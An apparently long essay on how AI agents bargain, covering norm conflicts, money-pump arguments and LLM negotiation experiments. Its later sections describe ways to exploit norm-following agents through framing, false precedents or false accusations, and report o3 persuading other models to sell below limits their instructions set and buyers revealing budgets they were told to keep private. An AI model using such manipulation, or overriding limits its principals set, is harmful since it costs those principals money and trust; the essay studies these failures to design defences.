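If Ann and Ben go out every week, one such norm is that both agents always book Bach, even if the other books something else. Continuing to book Bach is enough to punish a deviation, because it leaves the deviating side with nothing. Always booking Stravinsky is a similar norm. When a follower of the Bach norm meets a follower of the Stravinsky norm, each detects a deviation every week and responds by booking what it would have booked anyway. This definition of a norm needs only two players, whereas for Leibo and colleagues a norm depends on what strangers in general approve of.

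Stastny and colleagues trained agents on four games. Two of them, the prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are bargaining problems: the weekly concerts, and a version of the coin game in which cooperation benefits one player more than the other. Some agents learned one policy that maximised an explicit welfare function and another, for use after a defection, that hurt the other player as much as possible. Other agents used the learning method LOLA, which has no explicit welfare function and makes each agent account for its effect on what the other learns.

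The researchers then compared self-play, in which an agent plays with its training partner, with cross-play, in which it plays with an agent from a separate training run. When there was one obvious way to cooperate, agents typically cooperated in cross-play too. In the bargaining problems, agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play, and agents with different welfare functions did much worse. Cross-play could also fail when nobody had chosen conflicting principles for the agents. With LOLA, separate runs of the concert game settled on different concerts, and agents from those runs failed to coordinate when paired.

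In the lopsided coin game, the outcome depends heavily on which player follows which norm. The players can take a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and one of them gains more from it. Each player can also take a "disagreement coin" of its own colour without the other. The players' total payoff is largest if they take only cooperation coins, but an agent that also dislikes inequality wants the player who gains less to take a disagreement coin occasionally. In the table of cross-play scores, a pair scores 1 if it does as well as possible by at least one of these two welfare functions, and 0 if cooperation fails completely.

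| | Player 2 follows total only | Player 2 follows equality-minded norm only | Player 2 can follow either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 follows total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Player 1 follows equality-minded norm only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Player 1 can follow either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two mismatched pairs scored 0.12 and 0.92, probably because only one of these pairings provokes punishment. If the player who gains less follows the equality-minded norm, it takes a disagreement coin, and a partner that cares only about the total treats this as a defection and punishes it. If the players swap norms, the one who gains less never takes the coin, so there is nothing to punish.

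### Agents that can change norm

The agents in the last row and column are norm-adaptive, meaning they can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Each has a list of welfare functions and starts with one of them. If the other player's moves fit a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its list. It punishes only after checking that the other player isn't following another norm.

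The score of 0.12 rises to 0.69 if player 2 can follow either norm, and to 0.91 if player 1 can. In the concert game, norm-adaptive agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no welfare function in common. Two agents that each pick either concert with equal probability will match on half of their attempts, so on average they waste one evening before they match. They can then keep booking the same concert.

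But a pair can earn a high score under either norm, so you can't tell from the score who gained. Suppose Ben's agent draws evenly until the agents match, but Ann's agent always books Bach. They still waste one evening on average before settling on Bach every week, so Ann's choice of agent wastes no extra evenings and raises her chance of getting her favourite concert from one half to certainty. Ben could switch to an agent that draws Bach only one time in ten. But if Ann's agent drew Bach nine times in ten, the two would match on only 18% of attempts and waste between four and five evenings on average before they did.

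A cleverer agent can't escape this trade-off. Stastny and colleagues prove a general limit, which works as follows when each agent aims for its own user's favourite concert:

1. Design Ann's agent to aim for Bach in a way that nobody can exploit. Ben's agent can then do no better against it than to book Bach as well, which gives Ben 1.
2. Design Ben's agent in the same way around Stravinsky. Ann's agent can then do no better against it than to book Stravinsky, which gives Ann 2.
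3. When these two agents meet, both limits apply, so Ann gets at most 2 and Ben at most 1.
4. Every efficient plan exceeds at least one limit. Bach gives Ann 4, Stravinsky gives Ben 2, and a coin toss gives both of them too much. The agents must therefore waste something.
5. To avoid the waste, one side has to relax its limit. If Ann's agent gives way to agents that hold out for Stravinsky, Ben gets 2 by holding out and only 1 by going along with Bach, so he has every reason to hold out.

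Letting the agents talk doesn't remove the limit. Ann's 2 and Ben's 1 are also only upper bounds, and two agents that keep booking different concerts get nothing.

The conflict then passes to the people who choose the agents. Suppose Ann and Ben can each send a rigid agent, which always books its user's favourite, or a flexible one, which draws evenly until the agents match. Leaving out the wasted evenings, these are their average payoffs, with Ann's first:

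| | Ben sends a rigid agent | Ben sends a flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ann sends a rigid agent | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Ann sends a flexible agent | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each person does best to send a flexible agent if the other sends a rigid one, and a rigid agent if the other sends a flexible one. Both would prefer to send the rigid agent, so they have another bargaining problem. If neither can find out what the other will send, there is an equilibrium in which each sends a rigid agent a third of the time, so in one case out of nine both send rigid agents and get nothing.

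### When the agents have no payoffs

Stastny and colleagues assume that every agent has a reward function and knows the other's. Much of their account doesn't depend on this. An agent doesn't need a reward function to comply with a norm, check whether someone else has deviated and respond in the customary way. Two agents that only follow norms can therefore keep booking different concerts forever. One of them can also be stubborn and the other yielding, and an outsider who knows what Ann and Ben wanted can work out which of them lost out.

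Without payoffs, though, the agents lose their reason to change. In the experiments, an agent recognises a rival norm by working out which welfare function the other player's moves would maximise, and it has learned to avoid failures because they reduce its reward. A dealer with no objective doesn't count a lost sale as a loss, so it will try another pricing rule only if one of its norms requires it, such as a norm that good dealers don't lose a sale over ten dollars.

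The agent would also have to recognise the other side's norm from behaviour, which current models often fail to do. *NormGym* (2026) tests how well agents complete tasks while respecting norms. Claude Opus 5 completed about 96% of the tasks, but it both completed the task and respected the norm in at most 55%, compared with 88% for people. A baseline model that had the norms in advance did both in about 90%, so discovering a norm seems to be harder than following it. On norms for allocating things, which are the closest to bargaining, the success rate fell to 67% for people and about 30% for Opus 5.

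Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a group adopt its norms by observing what the members approve and disapprove of. If so, an agent that joins an established market will soon price desks as everyone else there does. The outcome is less clear when two agents from groups with different customs meet as equals. In this theory, a convention's scope may be as narrow as one family's way of celebrating birthdays or wide enough to include strangers. Two agents can rely only on conventions that include them both. They may even fail to notice each other's disapproval, because the words and gestures that express it are partly conventional.

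Letting agents punish one another doesn't solve this. In an experiment with human players, the option to punish raised contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) simulated the same experiment with language models of several sizes, and their contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished generous players more than stingy ones. Larger models may do better, but punishment can support a norm only if the players agree on what is worth punishing.

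### Three communities plan a festival

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing agents of this kind in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Three language-model agents, each prompted to uphold a different community's norms, had to plan a cultural festival together. One represented an East Asian community that valued collective honour and harmony and wanted a large midday performance, a banquet at round tables, and freedom to film and share the event. Another represented a South Asian religious community that required absolute silence at midday, bare feet in sacred areas and strict separation of vegetarian food. The third represented a modern Western community that was concerned with safety, privacy and consent, insisted on shoes and preferred a buffet.

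In each of ten rounds, the three agents stated their positions at the same time. A fourth agent then summarised the positions, listed the conflicts and scored the group's progress from 0 to 10. A score above 6 meant the agents had resolved the core conflicts and the plan was feasible, but Huang and colleagues counted a run as successful only if it reached 8. They ran the negotiation three times with a summariser that only reported, and three times with one that also proposed compromises.

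Without proposals, the scores started low and fluctuated. One run passed 8 at times after the seventh round, while the other two stayed near 5. In one of those two, the East Asian community's agent moved its performance from noon to eleven, but the concession didn't lead to a stable plan. The religious community's agent had described the midday silence as a "spiritual necessity", which left no obvious terms on which it could compromise. With a mediating summariser, all three runs improved sharply by the second or third round and ended between 9 and 10. The summariser's proposals included rescheduling the performance to protect part of the silence, and replacing the rule about shoes with flooring built to make bare feet equally safe.

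The difference is large, but it comes from six runs, and the mediator judged its own success. An agent that has just proposed a compromise may be too ready to record that everyone has accepted it. Nobody from the three communities judged the plans, and the agents worked from short, rather stereotyped descriptions. Still, the experiment shows that agents can stay deadlocked when they only restate their norms to one another, and that an outside proposal can change what they say they will accept.

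### A norm for choosing norms

A rule about which rule applies can settle such a dispute. Stastny and colleagues call this a higher-order norm, meaning a norm whose compliant policies are norm-adaptive. For example, buyers and sellers might follow the seller's pricing rule in a shop and the buyer's rule when the seller visits the buyer's home. This suits agents without payoffs because they only need to recognise where they are. Agents also gain nothing by holding out, since that doesn't change where they are.

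The parties can also disagree about the higher-order norm. For Ann and Ben, tossing a coin is the plan that the product principle recommends, so it isn't a neutral procedure. An agent committed to the largest minimum has a principled reason to refuse it, because the coin toss gives Ben an expected 1.5, while Stravinsky would give him 2. People who can predict each procedure's outcome may argue about procedures just as they argued about concerts.

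Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* considers ways for developers to prevent bargaining failures between their systems, including agreements among themselves and perhaps a jointly built system. Developers may find it easier to agree before they know which side their agents will be on. A developer whose agents will act for both buyers and sellers has little to gain from a rule that favours sellers, but a company that sells agents only to landlords could gain from a rule that favours landlords.

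### A shared authority

Parties that can't agree on a rule may still accept the same judge. In a theory by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, a classification institution sorts a group's behaviour into what members may punish and what they may not. It could be a court, a chief, a council of elders or, in a small group, the common understanding. Ordinary members do most of the punishing, by criticising offenders, mocking them or refusing to deal with them. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell explain that the theory starts from punishment because if people reliably punish the same things, others will avoid doing them.

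Suppose a town's used-furniture traders let a committee decide what counts as overcharging, and the committee rules that charging half the original price is acceptable. A buyer who believes in splitting the difference can keep that belief, but bystanders won't support him if he calls a seller who follows the ruling greedy. Neither side has given in to the other, so sellers don't learn from the ruling that being stubborn with buyers works.

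For this to work, the group needs a single set of classifications. People belong to households, workplaces, religions and countries, each with its own rules, so an authority has to decide which group's rules apply to what. The essay's example is the American constitution, under which a religious group may shun members for immodest dress but may not abuse children. The authority must also be stable, general, clear and neutral, and reason impersonally, or people will stop basing their punishments on its rulings. An authority with these qualities can change a rule without causing disorder, as when a legislature makes seat belts compulsory.

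Hadfield and Weingast assume that everyone pursues their own interests, which makes it hard to explain why anyone would take the trouble to punish. Norm-following agents may punish simply because members of their group do. The essay allows for something similar, since a group could enforce a duty to punish like any other norm. But an agent that punishes out of custom still has to know whose rulings to follow.

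*Normative Modules* (2024) describes an early attempt to build this ability into a language-model agent. The agent joined a group that harvested fruit, where one or more institutions announced which fruit was acceptable. It predicted whether the group and each institution would criticise each possible action, then gave more weight to the institutions that agreed with the group. It identified the institution the group actually followed faster than an agent without this module. When there was only one institution and the group ignored it, the agent usually learned to ignore it too. The agent was built to maximise its rewards, and criticism counted against them, but an agent that only wants to know what the group considers proper could use the same method to find the authority.

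Deferring to authority can also lead agents to wrong decisions. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, five agents took turns preparing a patient's treatment plan. One agent worked out the right plan from clinical guidelines, and the next, playing a senior clinician, recommended a wrong one. When the prompts of the last two agents described the clinician as highly experienced, the final plan was wrong in all ten runs, even though the prompts also warned that authorities can make mistakes. Without the description, the final plan was right in all ten runs. Agents that settle disputes by deferring to an authority need some way to check that the authority deserves its position.

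### Compromise without a common principle

Sometimes the two sides have no rule for choosing between their norms and no judge they both accept. The French school of conventions, a group of economists and sociologists that formed in the 1980s, studied how people reach agreement in such cases. In *On Justification* (1991), Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot describe six standards of worth that people appeal to in public disputes: market value, technical efficiency, civic equality, domestic ties such as loyalty and tradition, fame, and inspiration. Each standard has its own test, so a rival bid counts as evidence of market value and a sound joint as evidence of technical quality.

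People can therefore disagree over the price of a desk in two ways. Suppose the seller asks $90 because another customer would pay that much. The buyer may doubt that this customer exists. In that case, both accept that the price should depend on what someone else would pay, and they only need to find out what that is. Or the buyer may object that neighbours shouldn't treat each other like bidders at an auction. Evidence of another customer won't settle that objection, because the buyer rejects this way of setting the price. The second dispute is a normative disagreement, in which the parties give reasons and don't need utilities.

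According to Boltanski and Thévenot, the parties can end such a dispute by agreeing to use one standard, or by making a private deal that suits them both and that they don't try to justify to anyone else. They can also compromise, leaving open which standard is right and looking for something that respects both. Workers' rights are an example from the book, joining the civic idea of rights to the industrial idea of productive labour. The festival's flooring is another, because it would meet the demands for safety and sanctity without ranking one above the other.

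*On Justification* draws its standards from classics of political philosophy and manuals for business managers, so it offers a vocabulary for these disputes but little evidence of how often each ending occurs. Its view of compromise is consistent with *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), which argues that societies manage deep disagreement by continually inventing and repairing arrangements that let people with different outlooks live together and cooperate on practical goals, and rarely overcome it by converging on one view.

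Boltanski and Thévenot regard compromises as fragile because either side can reopen the question by insisting that only its own standard should apply. A seller who takes $9 off the $90 desk as a favour to one neighbour may have to argue about the discount again with the next. If the shop has a printed rule that neighbours get 10% off, the price is still $81, but a new dealer can apply the rule without having heard the argument.

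## Money pumps and agents without a utility function

An agent that judges each sale by whichever norm fits the occasion may contradict itself from one trade to the next, and a trader could profit from the contradictions. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it began with. Some AI researchers argue that any sufficiently advanced agent will avoid such losses, and will therefore act as if it were maximising expected utility. If they are right, capable agents can't remain without a utility function.

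The strongest statement of the case is Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). It opens with a new professor whose dean offers a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor would give up $500 to move up one rank, but would drop two ranks for an extra $1,000. The professor therefore pays the dean $20 to move from full to assistant professor, $20 more to become an associate, and another $20 to become a full professor again. The professor now has the original contract but has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

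### Three swaps for three dollars

A firm's purchasing agent could do the same with desks. Suppose it has an oak desk and prefers steel to oak, walnut to steel, and oak to walnut, and would pay more than $1 for each swap. A trader offers steel for oak, then walnut for steel, then oak for walnut, charging $1 each time. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with the oak desk, $3 poorer. No utility function could produce these preferences, because steel would need a higher number than oak, walnut a higher one than steel, and oak a higher one than walnut.

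The pump works only if four things are true of the agent and its surroundings:

1. The agent accepts any swap it finds acceptable, and will pay at least a small amount for something it prefers.
2. It doesn't look ahead to later offers.
3. It ignores what it has already given up.
4. Someone can offer it the right swaps in the right order.

Gustafsson's argument doesn't require the last condition to be common. If a set of preferences would lead to a pointless loss in some possible situation, he considers those preferences irrational in every situation, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. The firm would care much more about how often such traders turn up.

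The third condition attracts the most criticism. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions why anyone should accept it. Gustafsson assumes that only the options an agent can still reach bear on what it is rational to choose now, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Contrary to the post's title, the agent can still remember the oak desk under this principle, but the memory gives it no reason to refuse the next swap.

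### When neither option is better

An agent can also lose money without circular preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) imagines an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and preferring neither. If the agent were indifferent, adding $1 to the egg would make the agent prefer it, just as an extra dollar would decide between two equal piles of cash. But this agent still has no preference when a dollar is added to the egg or taken away. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and preferences that contain one are incomplete.

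The owner swaps the egg for the album, which is acceptable. Later the trader offers the egg back for the album and $1, which is also acceptable. The owner has the egg again but is $1 poorer.

A utility function can't represent the gap either. It would have to give the album the same number as both the egg and the egg minus $1, although the owner prefers the egg to the egg minus $1. *Why Not Subagents?* makes this point with the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them.

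Philosophers have long used small improvements like the extra dollar to argue that preferences can be incomplete. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) claim in *Small amendment arguments* that such cases need not show a problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the underlying ranking is complete.

This pump is also less reliable than the one with three desks. The egg's owner could refuse either swap without going against any preference, which makes this what Gustafsson calls a non-forcing pump. If the owner refuses the second swap, the trader has only exchanged an album for an egg.

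### How a description can work the pump

A norm-following agent can make the three desk swaps without having circular preferences, or any preferences at all. In the model of Leibo and colleagues, a framing function turns the contents of the agent's workspace into the prompt that its network completes. A trader who describes the situation supplies some of those contents. Suppose the firm's founder once worked at the oak desk, and the trader says something different before each swap:

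| What the trader points out | Norm the agent applies | Swap | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff get sore backs at fixed desks | Good employers provide adjustable desks | Oak for steel | $1 |
| Clients see this desk first | A reception room should look handsome | Steel for walnut | $2 |
| The founder worked at the oak desk | A firm keeps its heritage | Walnut for oak | $3 |

Every statement is true and every norm is defensible. The agent never compares all three desks, so it never notices a contradiction. This form of the danger is more realistic because the trader only needs to find someone whose judgement depends on how a choice is described, not someone with circular tastes.

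The same can happen with the egg. If an agent's norms don't favour either the egg or the album, they permit both swaps but require neither. But if the trader describes each swap as a favour between neighbours, and the agent believes that good neighbours grant small favours, it has to accept both, so the description turns a non-forcing pump into a forcing one.

Some changes of judgement are sensible, though. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but who goes mountaineering when the only alternative is staying at home, because staying would then be cowardly. These preferences only look circular, because staying at home is a different outcome when it is cowardly. To stop people from explaining away every inconsistency like this, he counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference.

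The purchasing agent fails a similar test. If the founder's desk matters to the firm, it mattered before the first swap too, even though the trader mentioned it last. An agent with no preferences may not be irrational in Gustafsson's sense, but the firm ends up with the desk it started with and $3 less.

### Looking ahead

If the agent with circular preferences knew all three offers in advance, it could reason backwards from the last one. Once it had the walnut desk, it would pay to get the oak back, so accepting the second swap would leave it with oak and $3 poorer. That is worse than stopping at steel and being $1 poorer. The agent therefore accepts the first swap and refuses the second, avoiding the money pump and paying only $1 for a desk it prefers.

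Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version, and answers with another that he calls the Upfront Money Pump. The agent again starts with the oak desk and knows that the trader will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

1. Pay $1, keep the oak desk and hear no more offers.
2. Swap the oak desk for the walnut one, free of charge.
3. Swap the oak desk for the steel one, free of charge.

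The agent would accept the third offer, since it prefers steel to oak. Refusing the second therefore means getting steel, and it prefers walnut, so it would accept the second. Refusing the first therefore means getting walnut, and it prefers oak, even at a cost of $1. So it pays $1 for a desk it already had. By extending the scheme, Gustafsson gets an agent to pay more than $1,000,000. (An earlier paper, *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), also targets agents that look ahead.)

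This pump doesn't work on an agent that doesn't look ahead. The agent won't pay for what it already has, it refuses the walnut desk because it prefers oak, and it then takes the steel desk at no charge. A trader therefore has to know how far ahead the agent looks before choosing a pump.

Foresight is a weak defence for a norm-follower because, to reason backwards, the agent would have to predict what it will consider appropriate after hearing descriptions the trader hasn't given yet.

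### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen (1990) proposed that agents should be resolute, which means choosing the best plan at the start and carrying it out even if they later prefer something else. A resolute agent could plan to refuse every offer, and would keep the oak desk without paying anything.

Gustafsson finds six versions of this idea in the literature and rejects them all. He asks what reason an agent could have to act against its preferences, since they are supposed to include everything it cares about. If the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, it escapes the pump only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to show are irrational. If adopting the plan makes it unable to accept later offers, it is in a different situation from the one described. If it cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake, it is treating a sunk cost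 as a reason. He acknowledges that this last objection limits what people can rationally care about, which purely formal decision theory doesn't do.

These objections are much less damaging to an agent that never based its choices on preferences. A dealer who keeps a promise because that is what dealers do doesn't need a further reason each time. The practical drawback of resoluteness is that it makes an agent rigid. If the firm moves to an office where the oak desk won't fit through the door, an agent resolved to refuse every swap will refuse a useful one, unless its plan allowed for the move.

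### Refusing to go back for less

Thornley proposes a less demanding policy for agents with incomplete preferences, under which they never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. The egg's owner may still swap the egg for the album, but may not then swap the album for the egg minus $1, because that is worse than the egg the owner gave up. Keeping the album doesn't go against any preference.

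Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to choose against its preferences if the agent has transitive preferences (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), knows what offers are coming, and reasons backwards. Suppose an agent gives up X and must then choose between Y and Z. The policy could require it to choose against its preferences only if Y were worse than X and Z were worse than Y. Both remaining options would then be worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

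The guarantee doesn't extend to circular preferences. An agent that swaps oak for steel must then refuse walnut, because it ranks walnut below the oak it gave up. Refusing stops the pump, but it goes against the agent's preference for walnut over steel.

Gustafsson has a forcing pump for incomplete preferences too. The owner starts with the egg, and again the offers end once the owner accepts one:

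1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album minus $1.

At the last offer, either choice is acceptable. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave the owner with the album minus $1, which is worse than the album, and couldn't lead to anything better than the album, so a cautious owner would accept the third offer. At the second offer, the owner might either pay $2 or go on to get the album, since neither is better than the other. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost $2 and can't lead to anything better than paying $1, so the cautious owner pays the $1.

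Thornley's policy removes the reason for caution. An owner who has refused to pay $1 can't later choose to pay $2, and an owner who has refused the album can't later choose the album minus $1. The owner can therefore safely refuse all four offers and keep the egg.

Gustafsson would reply that rationality doesn't require such a policy. Once the album is gone, he sees nothing irrational in choosing the album minus $1 over the egg, since the owner doesn't prefer the egg. He may be right, but Thornley is asking whether advanced agents must end up with complete preferences, and for that question it is enough that an agent can follow the policy without losing anything. The firm, too, would be satisfied with an agent that reliably refused the bad swap, whether or not rationality required it to.

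Critics also say that an agent with this policy gradually acquires complete preferences. After the first swap, the egg's owner behaves like someone who prefers the album to the egg minus $1. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls this the trammelling concern and answers it with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but its choice was still arbitrary. For agents that don't know what choices lie ahead, Petersen proves that they don't complete their preferences at all if no new options appear, and that some sets of options always remain unranked if new options do appear.

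Petersen's rule refines one Bradley proposed in 2015, and it stops agents from missing sure gains as well as from accepting sure losses. An agent that refused every swap it didn't strictly prefer would avoid the egg pump, but it would also refuse to swap the egg for the album even if it knew the trader would next offer the egg plus $1 for the album.

The dispute over completeness also matters for the other three conditions in the standard case for expected utility: transitivity, independence (mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options doesn't change which is better) and continuity (a small enough chance of disaster can be outweighed). Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for all three assume complete preferences. Gustafsson had himself argued, in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, that the money pump for transitivity fails if incomplete preferences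 are rational. Work on money pumps continues, and *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity averse* builds one against agents that dislike bets with unknown odds.

Agents that rank their norms in a strict order violate continuity. If safety always comes first, such an agent will pay $50 to remove even the tiniest risk of injury. Gustafsson describes his argument against violating continuity as only almost a money-pump argument, since the agent does get something for its $50. Remembering past offers doesn't help the agent, because it never goes back to anything it gave up, so it would need a spending limit instead.

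### What a norm-follower has to remember

Thornley's policy suits a norm-following agent better than a goal-directed one. An agent that cares only about future results has no reason to consider the desk it gave up this morning. Norm-followers already treat the past as a reason for acting, as when they keep a promise or charge the customary price. The actors described by Leibo and colleagues also store every episode in memory, so they can keep the record the policy needs.

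But precedent can just as easily help the trader. An agent that has once paid $1 to replace oak with steel has a precedent for doing it again, and may go through the cycle more readily the second time. It may also fail to recall the relevant trades when it most needs to, because the framing of a situation affects which episodes it remembers. While the trader is talking about clients, the agent may recall other reception rooms instead of the desk it gave up an hour ago to spare someone's back.

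The agent therefore needs a record of what it has held and paid, and a norm of checking that record before every swap, however the trader describes it. It can then refuse to take back anything it once had if the swaps have left it with less money than it had then. This rule requires only the judgement that a desk with $1 is better than the same desk without it, so the agent doesn't have to rank oak against steel.

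Under this rule, the purchasing agent still pays $1 for steel and $1 for walnut, but it refuses to pay for oak or steel again. Three desks allow at most two paid swaps, and *n* desks allow at most *n* − 1. A trader with an endless supply of new desks could keep charging for swaps, so the firm should also set a budget. If the firm gives up a desk when a branch closes and needs it again when the branch reopens, buying it back at a slightly higher price may be sensible, but the agent would have to ask for permission.

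### Whether this amounts to a utility function

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) cites a proof that a record of purchases contains no money pump exactly when there is some well-behaved utility function for which each purchase maximised the utility of the goods minus their cost.

Suppose a customer buys two umbrellas at $10 each on a wet day and one at $5 on a dry day, paying $25. Buying one on the wet day and two on the dry day would have cost $20, so the record contains a money pump of $5, and no function of this kind fits it. But a customer who needed two umbrellas while it was raining made no mistake. The test counts the $5 as a loss because it treats an umbrella as the same good in any weather. A norm-follower's choices vary with the situation, so whether they contain a money pump depends largely on which differences between situations an observer counts.

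Even when a utility function fits an agent's choices, the agent need not have used it to choose. Suppose two copies of a dealer follow the same norms and Thornley's policy, and each starts with the egg. One keeps it, while the other swaps it for the album and then refuses to trade the album for the egg minus $1. An observer could fit a utility function to each record, ranking the egg higher for the first dealer and the album higher for the second. But the dealers are identical and either could have done what the other did, so neither function would have predicted the choice. The second dealer avoided a loss by remembering the egg and recognising a worse version of it, which an agent can do without a utility function.

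## Exploitation by goal-directed agents and the defences against it

A money pump needs several trades, but a goal-directed agent can often exploit a norm-follower's habits in a single sale. A buyer who wants the desk as cheaply as possible could make an absurdly low offer to a seller who always splits the difference. The buyer could pretend to be a neighbour, or invent an earlier sale for the seller to treat as a precedent. The buyer could also look for a way to obey the wording of a shop's rule while defeating its purpose. In a market where traders punish misconduct, a trader can falsely accuse a rival. No single defence works against all of these.

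### Offers that move the midpoint

Suppose the seller always asks $110 for the desk and then splits the difference with the buyer's opening offer. Every dollar that the buyer takes off the offer lowers the price by 50 cents:

| Buyer opens at | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $90 | $30 | $10 |
| $50 | $80 | $20 | $20 |
| $30 | $70 | $10 | $30 |
| $10 | $60 | $0 | $40 |

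The seller's limit of $60 keeps the price from falling further, because an offer below $10 would lead to a price that the seller must refuse. But a buyer who knows both the habit and the limit will open at exactly $10 and take the whole surplus, so the limit protects the seller only from a loss. Trading concessions dollar for dollar doesn't help, because two sides that start at $110 and $10 also meet at $60.

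Many hagglers also walk away from insulting offers. If the seller won't deal with anyone who opens below half the asking price, the lowest opening offer that works is $55. The price is then $82.50, and the seller gains $22.50.

This norm works best when the buyer knows about it. Suppose the buyer knows only that the seller's threshold for an insult is equally likely to be anywhere from $10 to $70. An opening offer of *b* in that range avoids insulting the seller with probability (*b* − 10)/60, and the buyer then gains 45 − *b*/2. The buyer's expected gain is largest when *b* is 50, so the desk sells for $80 two times in three, and the seller gains $13.33 on average. If the seller had announced a threshold of $70, the buyer would have opened at $70 and paid $90, and the seller would have gained $30. Splitting the difference therefore costs the seller money because the buyer chooses one of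 the two numbers, not simply because the seller is predictable.

The seller can exaggerate too. An asking price of $150 cancels out an opening offer of $10 and brings the midpoint back to $80.

### Fifteen thousand negotiations

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) measured how much opening offers and concessions matter when language models haggle. Five models from 2025 each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 product listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total. In 400 of the listings the buyer's maximum price was above the seller's minimum, and in the other 200 no price suited both. Neither side knew the other's limit.

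The seller posted a price, and the two sides then took turns for up to ten rounds. They could write to each other freely, but only a formal offer and a formal acceptance made a deal, so there was no doubt about whether a price mentioned in conversation was binding. Every model's prompt included an instruction to maximise its own gain and expert advice on tactics. None of the models was designed to be a norm-follower, but some conceded much faster than others.

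These are the results for the listings where a deal was possible, averaged over all five opponents. The shares count only completed deals:

| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Deals made as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Deals made as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
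| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. In each round it gave up 67% of the gain it still had to bargain with, compared with 47% for o3. If both had a limit of $100 for the desk and opened at $40, after two concessions at these rates Flash would offer $93 and o3 $83. Flash's negotiations were also the shortest.

Flash did worst as a buyer on both measures, although we would expect a buyer who gives way so quickly to at least get the desk. Bergemann and colleagues link the deals it missed to a general caution, which also made it walk away more often.

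As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its own limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. Its opening price for the desk would be about $182. o3 then lowered its price quickly enough to close the sale. It took 88% of the surplus from Flash but only 68% from another copy of itself, so the same opening earned more against a softer buyer. The researchers describe this as price discrimination, in which the seller learns what each buyer will pay through a series of offers, and a buyer who concedes early reveals it sooner.

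Five models are too few to separate the effect of being accommodating from the other differences between Flash and o3. Flash also did well as a seller, perhaps because the seller has the advantage of naming the first price. The result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that warm agents reach more deals, because warmth is partly a matter of manner, and Flash's problem was that it conceded too fast and left too soon.

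The 200 hopeless listings tested whether the models kept to their limits. Most did, but o3 was unusually good at talking sellers into a loss. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of these cases and Flash in 9.5%, although their instructions prohibited such deals and told them to check the arithmetic first. A limit that exists only in an agent's instructions is therefore not very reliable. Software that rejects any sale below $60 would enforce that limit whatever the buyer wrote.

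Training can also make an agent firmer. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate a stronger negotiator. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate but eroded the gains in surplus share. The researchers attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

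### Unequal agents in ordinary shopping

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested more products than Project Deal and also found price gaps between stronger and weaker models. The study, by a different team from PieArena's, had nine models buy and sell electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The seller tried to keep the price up, and the buyer tried to get the biggest discount within a budget.

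When DeepSeek-R1 played both roles, buyers got 6.1% off the retail price. A buyer running on the much weaker GPT-3.5 got only 3.0% off from the same seller. With GPT-3.5 selling and DeepSeek-R1 buying, the discount rose to 17.4%. In money, weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than the strong buyer did, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less than the strong seller. (These averages exceed $1 million a sale, so the houses dominate them.)

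Some sellers asked the buyer for its budget. Buyers had instructions not to reveal it unless they had to, but many answered anyway. Answering a direct question is polite in most conversations, but here it in effect disclosed the buyer's reservation price. The seller then named a price near the budget, even if that was above the retail price, and some buyers accepted.

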